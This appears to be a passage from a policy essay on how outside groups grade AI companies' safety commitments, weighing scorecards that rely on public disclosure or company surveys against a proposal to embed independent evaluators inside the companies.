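The groups that grade AI companies have had much less access than GAO or NISTA. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies on 30 questions about the White House commitments and gave no credit for anything a company hadn't disclosed. This makes the scores easy to check and gives companies a reason to publish more, but a company that keeps its commitments without disclosing how can score the same as one that neglects them.

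Suppose a company has good public evidence for 18 of the 30 questions, clearly fails three and has published nothing about the other nine. Its score is 60%. If it had met the other nine without disclosing it, its true score would be 90%. A scorecard could show "60% confirmed, 30% unknown" to avoid implying that the company had failed on 12 questions.

The Midas Project came closest to checking progress against a deadline when it graded companies on the Seoul commitments, but its grades are now mainly of historical interest because companies have since published new frameworks and rewritten old ones. Readers also can't tell from a letter grade alone whether a company was late, published a weak framework or both.

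The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses company surveys as well as public evidence. Surveys can reveal work that a company hasn't published, but the people answering them have an interest in the result. The institute based its "substantially implemented" label for Anthropic's framework on such answers, so the label was closer to a self-rating than an independent one. A scorecard could mark each finding as "confirmed" or "reported by the company." The institute's "not clear" label for Google DeepMind and Meta is less informative than a grade but less misleading than a zero.

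Outsiders can also keep track of old promises, as the Index did when it criticised developers for weakening theirs. If a company rates itself only against its current policy, its ratings won't show which commitments it has withdrawn, even if Karnofsky is right that people should judge each revision on its merits.

None of these scorecards shows whether a safeguard due next summer is on course today. To judge that, a rater needs the company's internal milestones, the dates it first set for them and recent test results, and better grading of public documents can't replace that information.

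### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Evaluators with enough access could fill much of this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

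In the example with 30 questions, an evaluator inside the company might confirm that the answer was yes for six of the nine unanswered questions and no for the other three. The score would then be 80%, with no questions left unanswered.

Evaluators could also find out that a safeguard was behind schedule before its deadline passed. If a company planned to finish testing a filter in March and hadn't begun by April, an evaluator could learn this from the project's records or its engineers. Someone reading the company's website might not learn of the delay until autumn, if at all.

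Besides access to buildings and meetings, evaluators would need the original plan and every later version. Otherwise, they could check only whether the company had met its latest deadlines. They should run or observe some tests themselves, because GAO's experience shows how much an auditor can depend on a team's own list of risks. They should also choose which safeguards to examine, because a company that makes the choice may send them to projects it already knows are in trouble and leave its green ratings unchecked.

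If a company pays its evaluators and can end their contract after a red rating, the evaluators have a strong reason to give amber instead. Fixed-term contracts and payment through an independent body would reduce that pressure.

Even well-protected evaluators can miss problems, as the NRC's inspectors did at Davis-Besse. People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to trust them too readily. Replacing some evaluators every year or two would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

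Ratings may also get worse when the evaluators first arrive. Officials told GAO in 2012 that a higher risk rating can be a sign of better management, because someone has found a risk that already existed. If an AI company went from two safeguards rated red to six in its first quarter with evaluators, it might be no less safe than before. Publishing the company's own ratings beside the evaluators' would show how much of the change came from having a new rater.

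Since September, most progress has been in setting deadlines. According to LaCasse, the developers that made promises to the Trump administration have until 31 December 2026 to find outside evaluators, though a company might meet this deadline by naming an evaluator who has not yet seen any documents. Anthropic's proposal on how governments can support such evaluators is due by 15 December. Neither deadline requires anyone to rate a company's safeguards against its original plan, so the evaluators' contracts will have to specify whether they can do this and publish the result.
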